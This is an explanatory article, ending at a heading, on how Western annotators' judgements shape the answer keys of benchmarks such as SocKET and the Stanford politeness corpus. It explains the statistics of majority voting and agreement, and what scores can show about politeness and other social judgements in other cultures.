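# Western annotators in benchmarks of humour, irony, politeness, sexism and empathy, and what the scores say about other cultures

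## How people's judgements become a benchmark's correct answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with an answer key. Developers run a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, on every item and report how often its output matches the key. The correct answer to a sum or a chemistry question follows from the subject, but no such answer exists for humour, irony, politeness, sexism or empathy, so researchers ask people. Annotators, also called raters, give each text a label or a score, and the researchers reduce these to a gold label, the one answer that the benchmark counts as correct. SocKET, a test of social knowledge built from 58 English tasks, combines many datasets labelled this way.

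Researchers have often paid workers in the United States and a few other Western countries for these judgements, using definitions written there. A model's score therefore measures how often it agrees with the particular people who answered a given question about a given set of texts. How similar the score would be with other annotators depends on how researchers got from the texts to the answer key.

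### One message, five raters

Suppose a team wants to test whether models recognise politeness. It collects messages from an online forum, including "Could you fix the link when you get a chance?" The team writes instructions with a definition of politeness, some examples, and a question with two permitted answers, "polite" or "not polite". It then posts the task on a crowdsourcing platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, where people do small jobs for small payments. Four of five workers answer "polite" and one answers "not polite". The majority answer, "polite", becomes the gold label, which is the answer counted as correct, and the published file often leaves out the fifth worker's answer. When a model is later given the same message and question, it earns a point if it outputs "polite" and is marked wrong if it gives the fifth worker's answer. Its accuracy is its total points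 divided by the number of items.

In *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) labelled 58,009 English comments from the discussion site Reddit with 27 emotions or "neutral". They first removed forums with a lot of offensive language, kept comments 3 to 30 words long (counting punctuation marks), and used an early model to even out the mix of emotions. Raters saw each comment without its author or forum, and were told to mark the emotions the writer expressed. Three people rated each comment, and two more rated it if the first three had no label in common. At least two raters shared a label on 94% of the comments and at least three on 31%, so for most comments the agreement was between exactly two people.

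Majority voting remains the most common way to settle on a label, according to *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), and it needs a rule for ties. The paper describes one from AfriHate, a collection of hate-speech data in African languages. When four raters split two against two, as happened in the Amharic, Oromo, Somali, Tigrinya and Yoruba data, the label "hate" won. That may be sensible for a content filter, but it means the designers, rather than a majority of raters, decided those labels. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, describes "ground truth", the usual name for a benchmark's answer key, as something researchers manufacture through choices made before and after the raters do their work. The review's tone is polemical, but its narrower point holds regardless, because changing the filter, the instructions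 or the tie rule produces a different key.

### What the vote does to a difference between groups

Suppose that 80% of the people in group A find a certain text polite, and 30% of the people in group B. A team picks five people at random from one group and takes the majority. If a share *p* of the group finds the text polite, the chance that at least three of the five do is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

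This comes to 0.94 for group A and 0.16 for group B. If one team hires from group A and another from group B, they will publish opposite gold labels about four times in five, even though neither has made a mistake. The vote also widens the gap between the groups, from 50 points in opinion to 78 points in the labels.

Adding a few members of group B to the pool changes little. If one rater in ten comes from B, the share who find the text polite falls from 80% to 75%, and the probability that the majority calls it polite is still 0.90.

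A mismatch between two sets of gold labels does not by itself show that two groups see things differently. If 55% of a single group find a text polite, two randomly drawn panels of five from that group will reach different majority verdicts 48% of the time. Telling a cultural difference from chance requires many items, or many raters per item.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items with yes/no labels, the gold labels of A and B differ on 20 of them, and a model matches A on 90. The model's score against B's labels depends on which ten items it got wrong by A's labels. Because there are only two possible answers, a model that disagrees with A on a disputed item agrees with B, and vice versa. If all ten errors are on disputed items, the model matches B on those ten and on the 80 undisputed items, for a score of 90. If all ten are on undisputed items, it matches B on the other 70 undisputed items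 and on none of the disputed ones, for a score of 70.

In general, let *a* be the model's accuracy against A, *d* the share of items on which the two keys differ, and *x* the share of items that are both disputed and answered A's way. Accuracy against B is then

*b* = (*a* − *x*) + (*d* − *x*) = *a* + *d* − 2*x*.

Now *x* cannot be larger than *a* or *d*, and it cannot be smaller than zero or than *a* + *d* − 1. Putting in the extremes gives

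|*a* − *d*| ≤ *b* ≤ 1 − |*a* + *d* − 1|.

If the answer keys from groups A and B differ on 20% of the texts (*d* = 20%), a model with a perfect score against A scores exactly 80% against B. With two labels, a model that scores 75% against A could score anywhere from 55% to 95% against B, so a model that looks weak may match the second group's judgements rather well. Two models could also change places, because one that scores 92% against A can reach at most 88% against B, while one that scores 88% against A can reach 92%. With more than two labels, a model can miss both keys on the same text. The highest possible score against B stays the same, but the lowest becomes the score against A minus *d*, or zero if that is negative. None of this can be worked out from A's labels alone, because finding *d* requires showing the same texts to group B.

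### Agreement inside a pool

Dataset makers usually vouch for their labels with a figure for inter-annotator agreement, that is, for how far the raters gave the same answers. The raw percentage misleads. Two raters who each call 90% of texts polite, picking at random, will agree on 82% of them by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ the share that luck would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1 and luck gives 0. Raters who agree on 80% of texts get 0.6 if each calls half the texts polite, and −0.11 if each calls 90% of them polite.

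Journals have typically expected a kappa of 0.6 or more. Subjective datasets often fall short. Belay and colleagues report 0.27 for GoEmotions and 0.46 for HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset. But kappa can be low even when raters mostly agree. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) had three Danish annotators judge whether test questions required local cultural knowledge. All three agreed on 84% of the questions, yet kappa was 0.25, because nearly every answer was "yes" and chance alone would have produced most of the agreement.

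An agreement coefficient such as kappa compares raters within one annotator pool, the group of people who label a dataset. If everyone in pool A labels one half of the texts polite and the other half not polite, and everyone in pool B does the reverse, kappa is 1 in both pools even though their answer keys disagree on every text.

In *Cross-replication Reliability*, Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) analysed judgements of the same videos of facial expressions by raters in Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur and Budapest, all using the same platform and task form. They computed an ordinary kappa within each city and a cross-kappa, which compares raters from one city only with raters from another. They also divided the cross-kappa by the geometric mean of the two cities' own kappas to allow for noise within each pool.

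| Emotion | Cities | Kappa within each | Cross-kappa | Allowing for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |

Raters in the two cities judge sadness almost the same way. On contentment, raters agree within each city but not at all between cities, a difference the within-city figures alone don't show. Raters in different cities also disagree about awe, but those in the same city barely agree about it either, so this is not clear evidence of a cultural gap. A follow-up, *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023), added a round with an international pool of raters and found the lowest agreement there on every emotion. This could be because the pool mixed people who read faces differently, or because its raters were less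 careful.

### Raters, questions and texts

Groups A and B have so far differed only in who their members are, a concern that comes from psychology. In *The Weirdest People in the World?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) argued that behavioural scientists generalise about humanity from people in Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic ("WEIRD") societies, who are often outliers compared with other people. They cited a count of subjects in leading psychology journals, in which 96% came from Western countries, home to 12% of the world's population, and 68% from the United States alone. They expected people across cultures to have many psychological similarities, but complained that such narrow samples can't show which findings are among them.

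Culture also affects ratings through the question raters are asked. Raters asked "Is this polite?" may judge wording, respect for rank or friendliness, depending on the definition they are given and the situation they are told to imagine. Even with identical instructions, raters from different cultures can end up doing different tasks. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, replied to Henrich and colleagues that people in different societies may play economic games differently because they interpret the situation differently, without any deep difference in psychology.

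The texts can also be unrepresentative. Reddit's users lean young and male, as Demszky and colleagues acknowledge, and a rater in another country who labels Reddit comments is judging how those users write. Translation does not remove the problem. He and van de Vijver's *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Research* (2012) gives the example of a questionnaire item about never making a long trip without checking the safety of one's car. However well it is translated, the item does not apply to most college students in developing countries.

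If a study changes the raters, the question and the texts all at once and finds a lower score, it cannot show which change was responsible. The three-city comparison is informative because only the raters changed. Published papers often omit the details needed to identify the cause. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published from 2018 to 2025. The papers reported how raters were recruited for 90.4% of the tasks, but reported the raters' command of the language for only 24.0% and released the instructions for 34.1%. Papers on subjective tasks were not systematically better at providing these details.

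A record usually contains a language or a country, and neither is the same as a culture. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of a medical question in Spanish, which may come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. In GoEmotions, the comments are in English and come from an American site, but all the raters were native English speakers from India. Demszky and colleagues cite earlier work in which Indian and US English speakers judged emotions along largely the same dimensions. This is evidence that judgements transfer between the two groups, though it came from tone of voice and not from writing. Country is also a coarse stand-in for culture, as many of those who use it admit. Belonging to a group doesn't determine a person's answers either. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research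 on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) warn against inferring individual labels from group identity, and cite a study in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time.

### What it means for a score to transfer

Taken most literally, the claim that a benchmark score transfers to another language or culture means that the same model does equally well there. If it matches American raters on 85% of items, it matches Korean raters on about 85% too. When both groups have labelled the same texts, the bound above limits how far apart the two figures can be. When the texts differ, the comparison is less reliable. He and van de Vijver reserve direct comparison of scores for tests that share both a unit and a zero point. They note that a new test built for one culture gives the best local fit, but its scores can't be compared numerically with those from the old test.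 A model that gets 85% on an English humour test and 70% on one written by Koreans may understand Korean humour less well, or the Korean jokes may be harder.

A weaker claim is that models keep their order across languages, so the best model on the English test is also the best elsewhere. Thellmann and colleagues tested this for factual knowledge with 29 models. They compared machine translations of MMLU, a collection of American exam questions, with tests written in the Nordic and Baltic countries. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. It reached 0.89 for tests that share curriculum content with MMLU but fell to 0.51 for questions about Swedish people and events, where roughly one pair of models in four swapped order. The Swedish test was also the only one without multiple-choice answers, so the format may account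 for part of the drop.

The most demanding claim is that both tests measure the same construct, meaning the quality behind the score. He and van de Vijver give filial piety as an example of a construct that overlaps only partly across cultures. In most cultures it includes respect and care for parents, while in China it also includes obedience and unlimited responsibility. A test made from the shared part would work without obvious problems in both places but leave out some of what the Chinese term covers.

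Matching ranks cannot establish this claim, because strong models tend to do well on everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out the usual requirement that tests of one construct should correlate more with each other than with tests of something else. If English and Japanese politeness scores rise together, that is weak evidence for the claim when mathematics scores rise with them just as closely. Thellmann and colleagues ran a related check, testing whether the translated score still helped to predict the local one after accounting for a model's size and its proficiency in the language. It did for Swedish entrance and licensing exams, but it added nothing significant for the Swedish facts, despite the rank correlation of 0.51.

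Individual test items can also behave differently across languages. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) ran about 100 models on translated mathematics problems in 11 languages and estimated how hard each problem was and how sharply it separated strong models from weak ones. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (identical order), agreement between languages was 0.54 for difficulty and only 0.19 for how sharply the problems separated the models. Those problems have the same numerical answer in every language, but a politeness test has no such fixed answer, because its right answer is whatever most of the raters said.

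## SocKET, a test of social knowledge built from 58 English tasks

SocKET (Social Knowledge Evaluation Tests) combines dozens of answer keys of this kind into one score. In *Do LLMs Understand Social Knowledge?*, Choi, Pei and colleagues (2023) took datasets that other researchers had already labelled, put them in a common format and wrote a prompt for each task. The benchmark's correct answers are therefore the original raters' judgements of, for example, a joke or a request.

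### From more than 100 candidates to 58 tasks

Choi and colleagues used research in linguistics, communication studies and psychology to define five categories: humour and sarcasm, offensiveness, sentiment and emotion, trustworthiness, and "social factors", which covers politeness, empathy, intimacy and complaints. They then searched the main language-technology conferences since 2015 and found more than 100 candidate datasets and tasks. They dropped any task on which BERT, a small early language model, scored above 0.95 after training, because it left little room for improvement.

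This left 58 tasks. The model picks a label in 43 of them, gives a number in eight, compares two texts in four, and marks the relevant words in three. The selection criteria cover topic, format and difficulty but not the raters, so a dataset could be included with any number of judgements per text and any level of agreement among raters.

All the tasks are in English. Choi and colleagues knew of a Spanish dataset for humour and a German one for offensive language, but did not find enough non-English datasets to form a meaningful group.

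The SocKET paper tested models in two ways. Fine-tuned models were trained on part of a dataset, with its gold labels, and tested on the rest. Zero-shot models got only the prompt and the text. The best fine-tuned model, DeBERTa-v3, averaged 0.73 with fewer than 100 million parameters. Among the zero-shot models, OpenAI's far larger GPT-3.5 averaged 0.56 and the best open model, FLAN-T5-XXL, averaged 0.55. Random guessing gave 0.32.

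Part of the gap between 0.73 and 0.56 may come from the scoring, which counted any output outside the permitted labels as wrong. Another part may arise because a trained model has learned how a particular group of annotators separated polite from impolite, while a zero-shot model has no examples of their labels. The experiment can't separate this effect from a better understanding of politeness.

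These scores are out of date, since the zero-shot models are all several generations old and, apart from GPT-3.5, had at most 13 billion parameters. *Prompt Refinement or Fine-tuning?* (2024) later reused 23 of SocKET's classification datasets to compare ways of adapting a model to such tasks. One method added label descriptions written by GPT-4 to the prompt. A model prompted this way classifies a text using GPT-4's description of "polite", which may differ from the definition given to the raters.

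### What goes into the average

Choi and colleagues report a mean score for each category and one for the whole benchmark. The overall mean is consistent with counting every task equally, which would give categories with more tasks more weight.

| Quality | Datasets (number of texts or pairs) | Tasks | Share of overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | HaHackathon (10,000); edited news headlines (15,095) | 3 | 5% |
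| Sarcasm and irony | SARC (321,748); ironic tweets (4,601) | 2 | 3% |
| Politeness | Stanford requests (10,956); a smaller style dataset (320) | 2 | 3% |
| Empathy | reactions to news stories (1,859) | 2 | 3% |
| Offensiveness | Jigsaw comments (200,703); Social Bias Frames (44,781); implicit hate (21,476); six others | 24 | 41% |

Six of the offensiveness tasks use the same Jigsaw comments with different questions, and seven more draw on a single collection about implicit hate. These 13 tasks outnumber those on humour, sarcasm, irony, politeness and empathy combined. The paper counts 35 source datasets, but it treats the four questions from Social Bias Frames as four datasets, and counting them as one gives 32.

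The overall score weights all 58 tasks equally, so a large cultural difference on a few of them would barely change it. If labels from Korean raters lowered a model's score by 0.30 on both politeness tasks and both empathy tasks, a very large drop, the overall score would fall by 0.30 × 4/58, or about 0.02. That is no more than the difference between DeBERTa-v3 and plain BERT.

The average also mixes scales. A model that guesses at random gets 0.50 on the tasks that require a number and 0 on those that require it to mark words. Scores from different tasks within the benchmark already fail He and van de Vijver's condition for direct comparison, which is that scores share a unit and a zero point.

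The paper's overview of the 58 tasks gives the size, format and metric of each, but has no columns for the raters' country, the platform used to recruit them or the number of people who judged each text. For example, it doesn't show that US residents judged the Stanford politeness requests. To find out whose judgements the 0.73 refers to, a reader has to check each source paper, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues' survey suggests that many such papers will leave out at least some of this information.

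Task names can also mislead. One of the four tasks from Social Bias Frames is called "sexyn", evidently for a yes/no question about sex, and someone looking for a sexism score might pick it. The overview doesn't define the label, which fits a question about sexual content at least as well as one about prejudice against women. A crude joke can be sexual without being sexist, so we can't treat a score on this task as evidence about sexism without knowing the wording that the raters saw.

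### Social knowledge and cultural knowledge

Choi and colleagues anticipated the objection that SocKET neglects culture. They reply that social knowledge, which the benchmark covers, is related to cultural knowledge but is a separate construct. By social knowledge they mean knowledge of how people deal with one another in conversation, especially in pairs. They write that the theories behind it often address "phenomena that are widely shared across cultures", whereas anthropology and cultural studies ask what is and isn't shared. They cite some cross-cultural evidence, a study of Japanese and Chinese, for the link between empathy and politeness.

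In the same passage, however, they grant that people in different cultures may perceive the shared phenomena differently. They note that judgments of politeness can depend on culture and gender norms, and that judgments of toxicity can depend on the reader's cultural identity. In their ethics statement, they also raise the concern that crowdsourced labels may not represent society, mention humour and offensiveness as tasks where this could do harm, and call for more inclusive datasets.

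The distinction is reasonable. Probably every society has ways of softening a request, and a model's training could capture this much without capturing how a junior employee in Seoul addresses a director. But SocKET's politeness items test agreement with gold labels that record how one group of raters perceived particular texts, rather than this general knowledge, and the paper's own distinction treats perception as the part that varies between cultures.

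The lack of context makes this worse. Choi and colleagues concede that the tasks don't specify the social setting, which can change what a message means. A rater who doesn't know whether a request goes to a friend or a superior has to guess, and will probably imagine a situation familiar from home.

The defence can still hold for a given task if raters elsewhere would give nearly the same labels, since one population's labels could then represent many. In the three-city study of facial expressions, raters in Budapest could have replaced those in Mexico City for judging sadness, but raters in Kuala Lumpur could not have done so for contentment. Whether agreement on irony or politeness is closer to that on sadness or contentment is an empirical question.

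Some evidence in SocKET suggests that labels carry over from one dataset to another. Choi and colleagues trained a model on each task and measured how well its output matched the gold labels of other tasks. Offensiveness labels carried over fairly well. Models trained on the Jigsaw comments predicted a separate dataset's label for abuse directed at a person better than a model trained on that label did. Politeness was also strongly linked to offensive language and hate speech. The labels in these datasets evidently have a lot in common, but the comparison uses only English data and leaves out the raters' backgrounds, so it can't show that what they share extends to other cultures.

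There were few links among the humour and sarcasm tasks. The category combines jokes, edited headlines and sarcastic comments, which may require different skills, so the scarcity of links isn't evidence of a cultural gap either. But it does mean we can learn little about humour as a single ability from a good average for the category.

### Who checked the benchmarks of 2026

Three newer benchmarks rely less on anonymous crowd workers, and two of them involve Chinese speakers. *NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a test in Simplified Chinese. Two researchers with psychology backgrounds adapted 88 of its 137 items from existing tests and wrote the other 49. Each item describes a situation, and the model ranks three responses from best to worst. Twelve trained evaluators rated the items for clarity, neutrality and fit with the intended ability, and the developers revised any item that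 scored below 3.5 out of 5. The paper describes the evaluators' training in detail but doesn't give their country.

Fourteen native Chinese speakers with a university education then took the test. They reproduced the official ranking on 70% of items, somewhat less often than five leading models (75%). The answer key is thus the experts' reading, which the models matched more closely than these members of the culture did. Chinese models had no advantage. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first with about 79% each, ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Pro (75%) and Qwen3.6-Plus (73%). With so few items the order is uncertain, but these scores don't support the idea that a model does best on tests from its developer's country.

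One item shows how a local norm can affect a score. In a scene of two people meeting for the first time, 71% of the human participants ranked an absurdly deep bow as the worst response. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 never ranked it worst, and GPT-5.5 explained the bow as a sign of politeness. Qi and colleagues warn that some norms in their test may not hold in other cultures.

SocialArena relies on annotators' judgements rather than a fixed answer key. In *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two models continue the same scene in character, and at least three annotators chose the better reply or called both good or both poor. Roughly half the annotators were native speakers of English and half were native speakers of Chinese. All three annotators gave the same verdict on 39% of the comparisons, compared with 6% expected by chance, and all three gave different verdicts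 on 8%.

Only this one of the three designs could readily compare two populations on the same material. But these agreement figures are for the whole pool, so they don't show whether a two-to-one vote divided English speakers from Chinese speakers or one careful reader from two hurried ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators' backgrounds may bias the results.

The scenes and instructions also contain assumptions. Qwen3, a Chinese model, wrote the scenes, loosely inspired by keywords from books in Project Gutenberg, an online library, and was prompted to use English names. Under the guidelines, annotators had to reject a compromise that solves a problem now but makes the character look weak and does harm later. People in different places may well disagree about when giving way looks weak. Internal reviewers also checked samples of the annotators' work and removed an annotator's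 batch if fewer than 75% of the samples passed. This catches carelessness but could also remove judgements that differ from the reviewers' for cultural reasons.

SoMBench, part of *ZenGen* (2026), goes furthest in requiring a single defensible answer. A language model drafted the scenarios and questions, and 15 students with psychology backgrounds checked them. Two students reviewed each item, and a third settled disagreements. The description of this step doesn't give the students' country. They first answered each question without seeing the key, which is a good way to expose ambiguity. But if they all share a background, a question can seem unambiguous to them even though people elsewhere would answer it differently.

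The best of 20 models scored 72% on SoMBench's 3,481 items. About half of those items are rewritten versions, and the developers preferred rewrites that made models fail. The score therefore reflects how they chose the items as well as what the models can do.

### Faulty items as another explanation

A low score may also come partly from bad questions. All five models did worst on NICE's 12 communication items, averaging 43%, and Qi and colleagues interpret this as a weakness of the models. But the human participants also did worst there, with 52%, and the evaluators had given the items their lowest average mark for clear wording and a reliable answer key.

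In *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2025) looked for such faults in three tests of social reasoning that are not part of SocKET. Two researchers reviewed every item under a senior colleague's supervision. Each item in SocialIQa, the largest test, describes an everyday situation and asks a question with three possible answers. The reviewers judged 576 of SocialIQa's 1,954 items (29%) faulty. Some repeated an answer option, some assigned an action to the wrong person, and some had several equally good answers.

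Removing these items raised GPT-4's score from 81% to 90% and that of o1, a later OpenAI model, from 80% to 92%. This reversed the models' ranking, although the raters, language and culture stayed the same. Based on these figures, o1 appears to have matched the answer key on roughly half of the faulty items and GPT-4 on roughly 60%, which would explain why o1 scored lower before the items were removed. Researchers comparing two language versions of a test could easily mistake such a reversal for a cultural effect.

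The models' scores also varied considerably with wording when Mousavi and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase each sound SocialIQa item in five ways. They checked a sample to confirm that the meaning had stayed the same. Translating a test changes the wording of every item, so scores are likely to change somewhat even if people in both cultures agree on all the answers.

Model errors helped guide the audit's search for faults, which may have exaggerated the gains. The audit's categories also overlap with culture. Of the 576 faults, 130 are "pragmatic", a class that includes culturally biased assumptions and answers at odds with common social behaviour. Researchers at universities in Italy and the Czech Republic decided what was common, and an answer they found odd may have seemed natural to the people who wrote it. Even if these 130 items are not counted as faulty, 23% of the test is, mostly for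 reasons that don't depend on the reader's culture.

When raters elsewhere reject a gold label, new raters from the original population can help show whether the item is faulty or culture-bound. If they reject the label too, the item is probably faulty, but if they accept it, the two populations differ in how they judge the item. Applying this check to SocKET would first require finding out who the original raters were.

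## Politeness: requests rated by US residents, then by speakers of other languages

The larger of SocKET's two politeness datasets is the Stanford Politeness Corpus, which comes from *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues, 2013). It contains 4,353 requests from Wikipedia, where editors write to each other about changes to articles, and 6,604 from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Each request has two sentences, the second ending in a question mark. Five people rated each one by moving a slider between "very impolite" and "very polite".

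The researchers recruited all their raters from US residents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, asked about their language background and gave them a paraphrasing task to check that they read carefully. (US residents differ among themselves too, and POPQUORN, a later dataset, recruited raters to match the make-up of the US population.) The researchers asked raters to imagine that each request came from a co-worker by email, so everyone judged the same situation, but it differed from the one in which the editors had written their messages. A rater in another country given the same instruction would probably picture a different kind of office.

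Some people give high scores more readily than others, so the researchers rescaled each rater's scores to the same mean and spread before averaging the five scores for each request. The average request therefore scores 0, and the standard deviation is 0.7. "Polite" here means more polite than the other requests in the corpus, so the scores can't show whether the raters found the requests polite overall.

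### What the raters rewarded

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues searched the Wikipedia requests for 20 strategies and, for each strategy, averaged the scores of the requests that contained it. A random sample of requests would average 0, with 25% of them in the most polite quarter.

| Strategy | Example | Average score | In most polite quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | "I really appreciate…" | +0.87 | 78% |
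| Compliment | "Nice work so far" | +0.78 | 70% |
| "By the way" | "By the way, where did you find…" | +0.63 | 58% |
| "Please" inside the sentence | "Could you please say more" | +0.49 | 57% |
| "Could" or "would" | "Could you…" | +0.47 | 52% |
| "Can" or "will" | "Can you…" | +0.09 | 27% |
| Direct question | "What is your native language?" | −0.27 | 15% |
| "Please" at the start | "Please do not remove…" | −0.30 | 22% |
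| Blunt opening | "So can you retrieve it or not?" | −0.43 | 9% |

"Can you" and "could you" ask for the same thing, but only requests with "could" or "would" score clearly higher for politeness. A model does well on this corpus if it treats indirect wording as more polite and has learned that "please" at the start of a sentence usually introduces an order. But the averages don't isolate the effect of a single word, because speakers combine strategies. For example, "please" inside a sentence often follows "could you".

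### The half that became the test

The raters often disagreed about which side of the midpoint a request belonged on. The researchers sorted the requests by score and divided them into quarters. In the least polite and most polite quarters, all five raters chose the same side for 37% to 62% of requests, depending on the site. In the two middle quarters they did so for only 3% to 8%, compared with about 6% if each rater had tossed a coin.

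Part of this contrast follows from the sorting, since a request that all five raters find polite will tend to have a high average. But when the researchers shuffled the scores at random, full agreement stayed below 20% in every quarter, so sorting alone does not explain the raters' agreement at the extremes. The researchers concluded that the middle scores were less reliable and tested their classifiers only on the top and bottom quarters. This left out the disputed half of the corpus and reduced the task to a choice between "polite" and "impolite".

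Even on the remaining half, Americans didn't fully reproduce the answer key. Three new raters judged each request under the same procedure, and their average fell on the same side as the original label for 87% of the Wikipedia requests and 81% of the Stack Exchange ones. A model that scores in the 80s agrees with the key about as well as a second American panel does. SocKET's count of 10,956 texts suggests that it includes the whole corpus. If so, its politeness score also covers many requests on which five Americans seldom agreed.

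### A theory of politeness and its critics

The corpus consists of requests because of a theory about them that Brown and Levinson (1987) set out in *Politeness*. They studied English, Tamil (spoken in south India) and Tzeltal (a Mayan language of Mexico), and found that speakers of these unrelated languages construct polite sentences in closely parallel ways. They explained the parallels by a concern for "face", the public self-image that they believe people everywhere want to protect. Face includes the wish that others approve of one's wants (positive face) and the wish to act without interference (negative face).

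A request threatens the hearer's negative face because it puts pressure on them to do something. Speakers reduce the threat by apologising, hedging or asking indirectly ("Would you mind…?"), which Brown and Levinson call negative politeness. Positive politeness, such as a compliment or a sign of solidarity, appeals to positive face instead. How much softening an act needs depends on its weight,

*W* = *P* + *D* + *R*,

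where *P* is the hearer's power over the speaker, *D* is the social distance between them, and *R* is how serious an imposition the culture considers the act to be. The theory therefore leaves room for cultural variation. Its claim to universality concerns the principles, and Brown and Levinson expected people to apply these differently in different cultures and subcultures.

The main objection from East Asian pragmatics, the study of language in use, concerns negative face. Matsumoto (1988), in *Reexamination of the universality of face*, argued that Japanese speakers care most about their position in a group and their acceptance by it, and much less about protecting a personal territory. One of her examples is "Today is Saturday", which in Japanese can end in *da*, *desu* or *degozaimasu*, depending on who is listening. The sentence imposes nothing on anyone, yet the speaker must still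 choose a level of politeness. Sachiko Ide, another critic, called this *wakimae*, or discernment, meaning that speakers follow the forms a situation prescribes. She contrasted it with the deliberate strategies that Brown and Levinson concentrate on.

Defenders of the theory have tried to explain the Saturday example with the formula for *W*, arguing that a more powerful listener makes the threat heavier and the ending more polite. Haugh (2005), in *The importance of "place" in Japanese politeness*, replies that this doesn't explain why a remark about the day of the week should threaten anyone. He proposes that Japanese politeness rests on acknowledging a person's place, both as a member of a group and in relation to others.

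Pizziconi (2003), in *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language*, agrees with the critics that Brown and Levinson paid too little attention to fixed norms. But she argues that the Japanese evidence fits their two kinds of face, and that cultures differ in what counts as losing face and in how openly people must attend to face. Leech (2007), in *Politeness: Is There an East-West Divide?*, also found enough in common between English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean to reject such a divide.

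Haugh's reply seems right about the Saturday sentence, but it limits the theory more than it refutes it, because people everywhere may still soften requests in similar ways. A dataset of requests can test whether they do, but it can't test Matsumoto's objection, which is largely about sentences that aren't requests.

More recent models also favour negative politeness in their writing. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) had people and three models, including GPT-4o, give feedback on performances such as a presentation. The models relied on hedging and indirectness even where people tended to build rapport. Human evaluators still preferred the models' replies in 66% of comparisons.

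Readers with other norms might not share that preference. Leech and Larina (2014), in *Politeness: West and East*, describe an English invitation to tea that adds "but I am sure you are very busy". The added words give the guest an easy way to refuse, but they report that a Russian would find them rather impolite, because Russians show sincerity by insisting.

### Nine languages and one set of American labels

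If the principles behind polite requests are universal, a model trained on American ratings should also be able to judge requests in other languages. Srinivasan and Choi (2022) built the *TyDIP* dataset to test this. They kept the two-sentence format and collected 500 requests in each of nine languages from that language's own Wikipedia, so none are translations. Three native speakers, recruited through Prolific, scored each request from −3 to +3. The test again used only the top and bottom quarters, 250 requests per language.

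Srinivasan and Choi trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, on 1,926 English requests with the American labels, then tested it in the other languages without further training. Guessing would score 50%. The last two columns of the table show how closely pairs of raters agreed, measured by rank correlation, on requests in their own language and in English.

| Language | Model accuracy | Rater agreement, own language | Rater agreement, English |
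|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89% | – | – |
| Hindi | 87% | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Afrikaans | 86% | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Vietnamese | 84% | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Spanish | 84% | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| French | 82% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Hungarian | 81% | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Korean | 78% | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Tamil | 78% | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Russian | 67% | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Average of the nine | 81% | 0.46 | 0.36 |

Srinivasan and Choi take the accuracy figures as support for the universality of politeness. The figures are good evidence that much carries over from English, since the model had seen no politeness ratings in any of the nine languages. With 250 requests per language, the margin of error is about five points, so the gaps between English and Hindi, Afrikaans, Vietnamese or Spanish may be due to chance.

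The average drop from English is about eight points, but changing websites within English can evidently lower scores as much as changing languages. In the original study, the best classifier scored 84% on Wikipedia when trained there and 75% when trained on Stack Exchange. The models are too different for an exact comparison.

The model was probably not just recognising formal wording either. A version trained on English formality labels scored only 53% to 64% on the nine politeness tests. But those labels came from Yahoo Answers, so the change of website may partly explain the low scores.

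Russian is the clearest exception. Its raters agreed with one another slightly more than the average for the nine languages, so noisy labels are unlikely to explain the model's score of 67%. GPT-3, given only the question "Is this request polite?" and no examples, averaged 71% across the nine languages. Russian was the only language where it beat the model trained on American labels, by 69% to 67%. The two-point difference means little in itself, but in every other language the model trained on American labels beat GPT-3 by at least five points.

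One possible reason, from Leech and Larina, is that Russians often make direct requests such as "Help me, please", which sound polite even to strangers, and have fewer degrees of indirectness to choose from. A model that has learned to associate "could you" with politeness would then have fewer cues to use in Russian. This is speculation, since Srinivasan and Choi didn't test it, and XLM-RoBERTa may simply have handled these Russian texts badly.

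The same ambiguity affects Korean. Srinivasan and Choi compared each rater with the average of the other two and found that individual raters matched it around 90% of the time, and agreement was especially strong in Korean and Hungarian. The model was at least ten points behind the raters in six of the nine languages. It missed something that native speakers largely agreed on, which could be local norms of politeness or just the meaning of the sentences. XLM-RoBERTa and GPT-3 are several generations old, so current models may well do better on both.

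### The same English requests, judged from abroad

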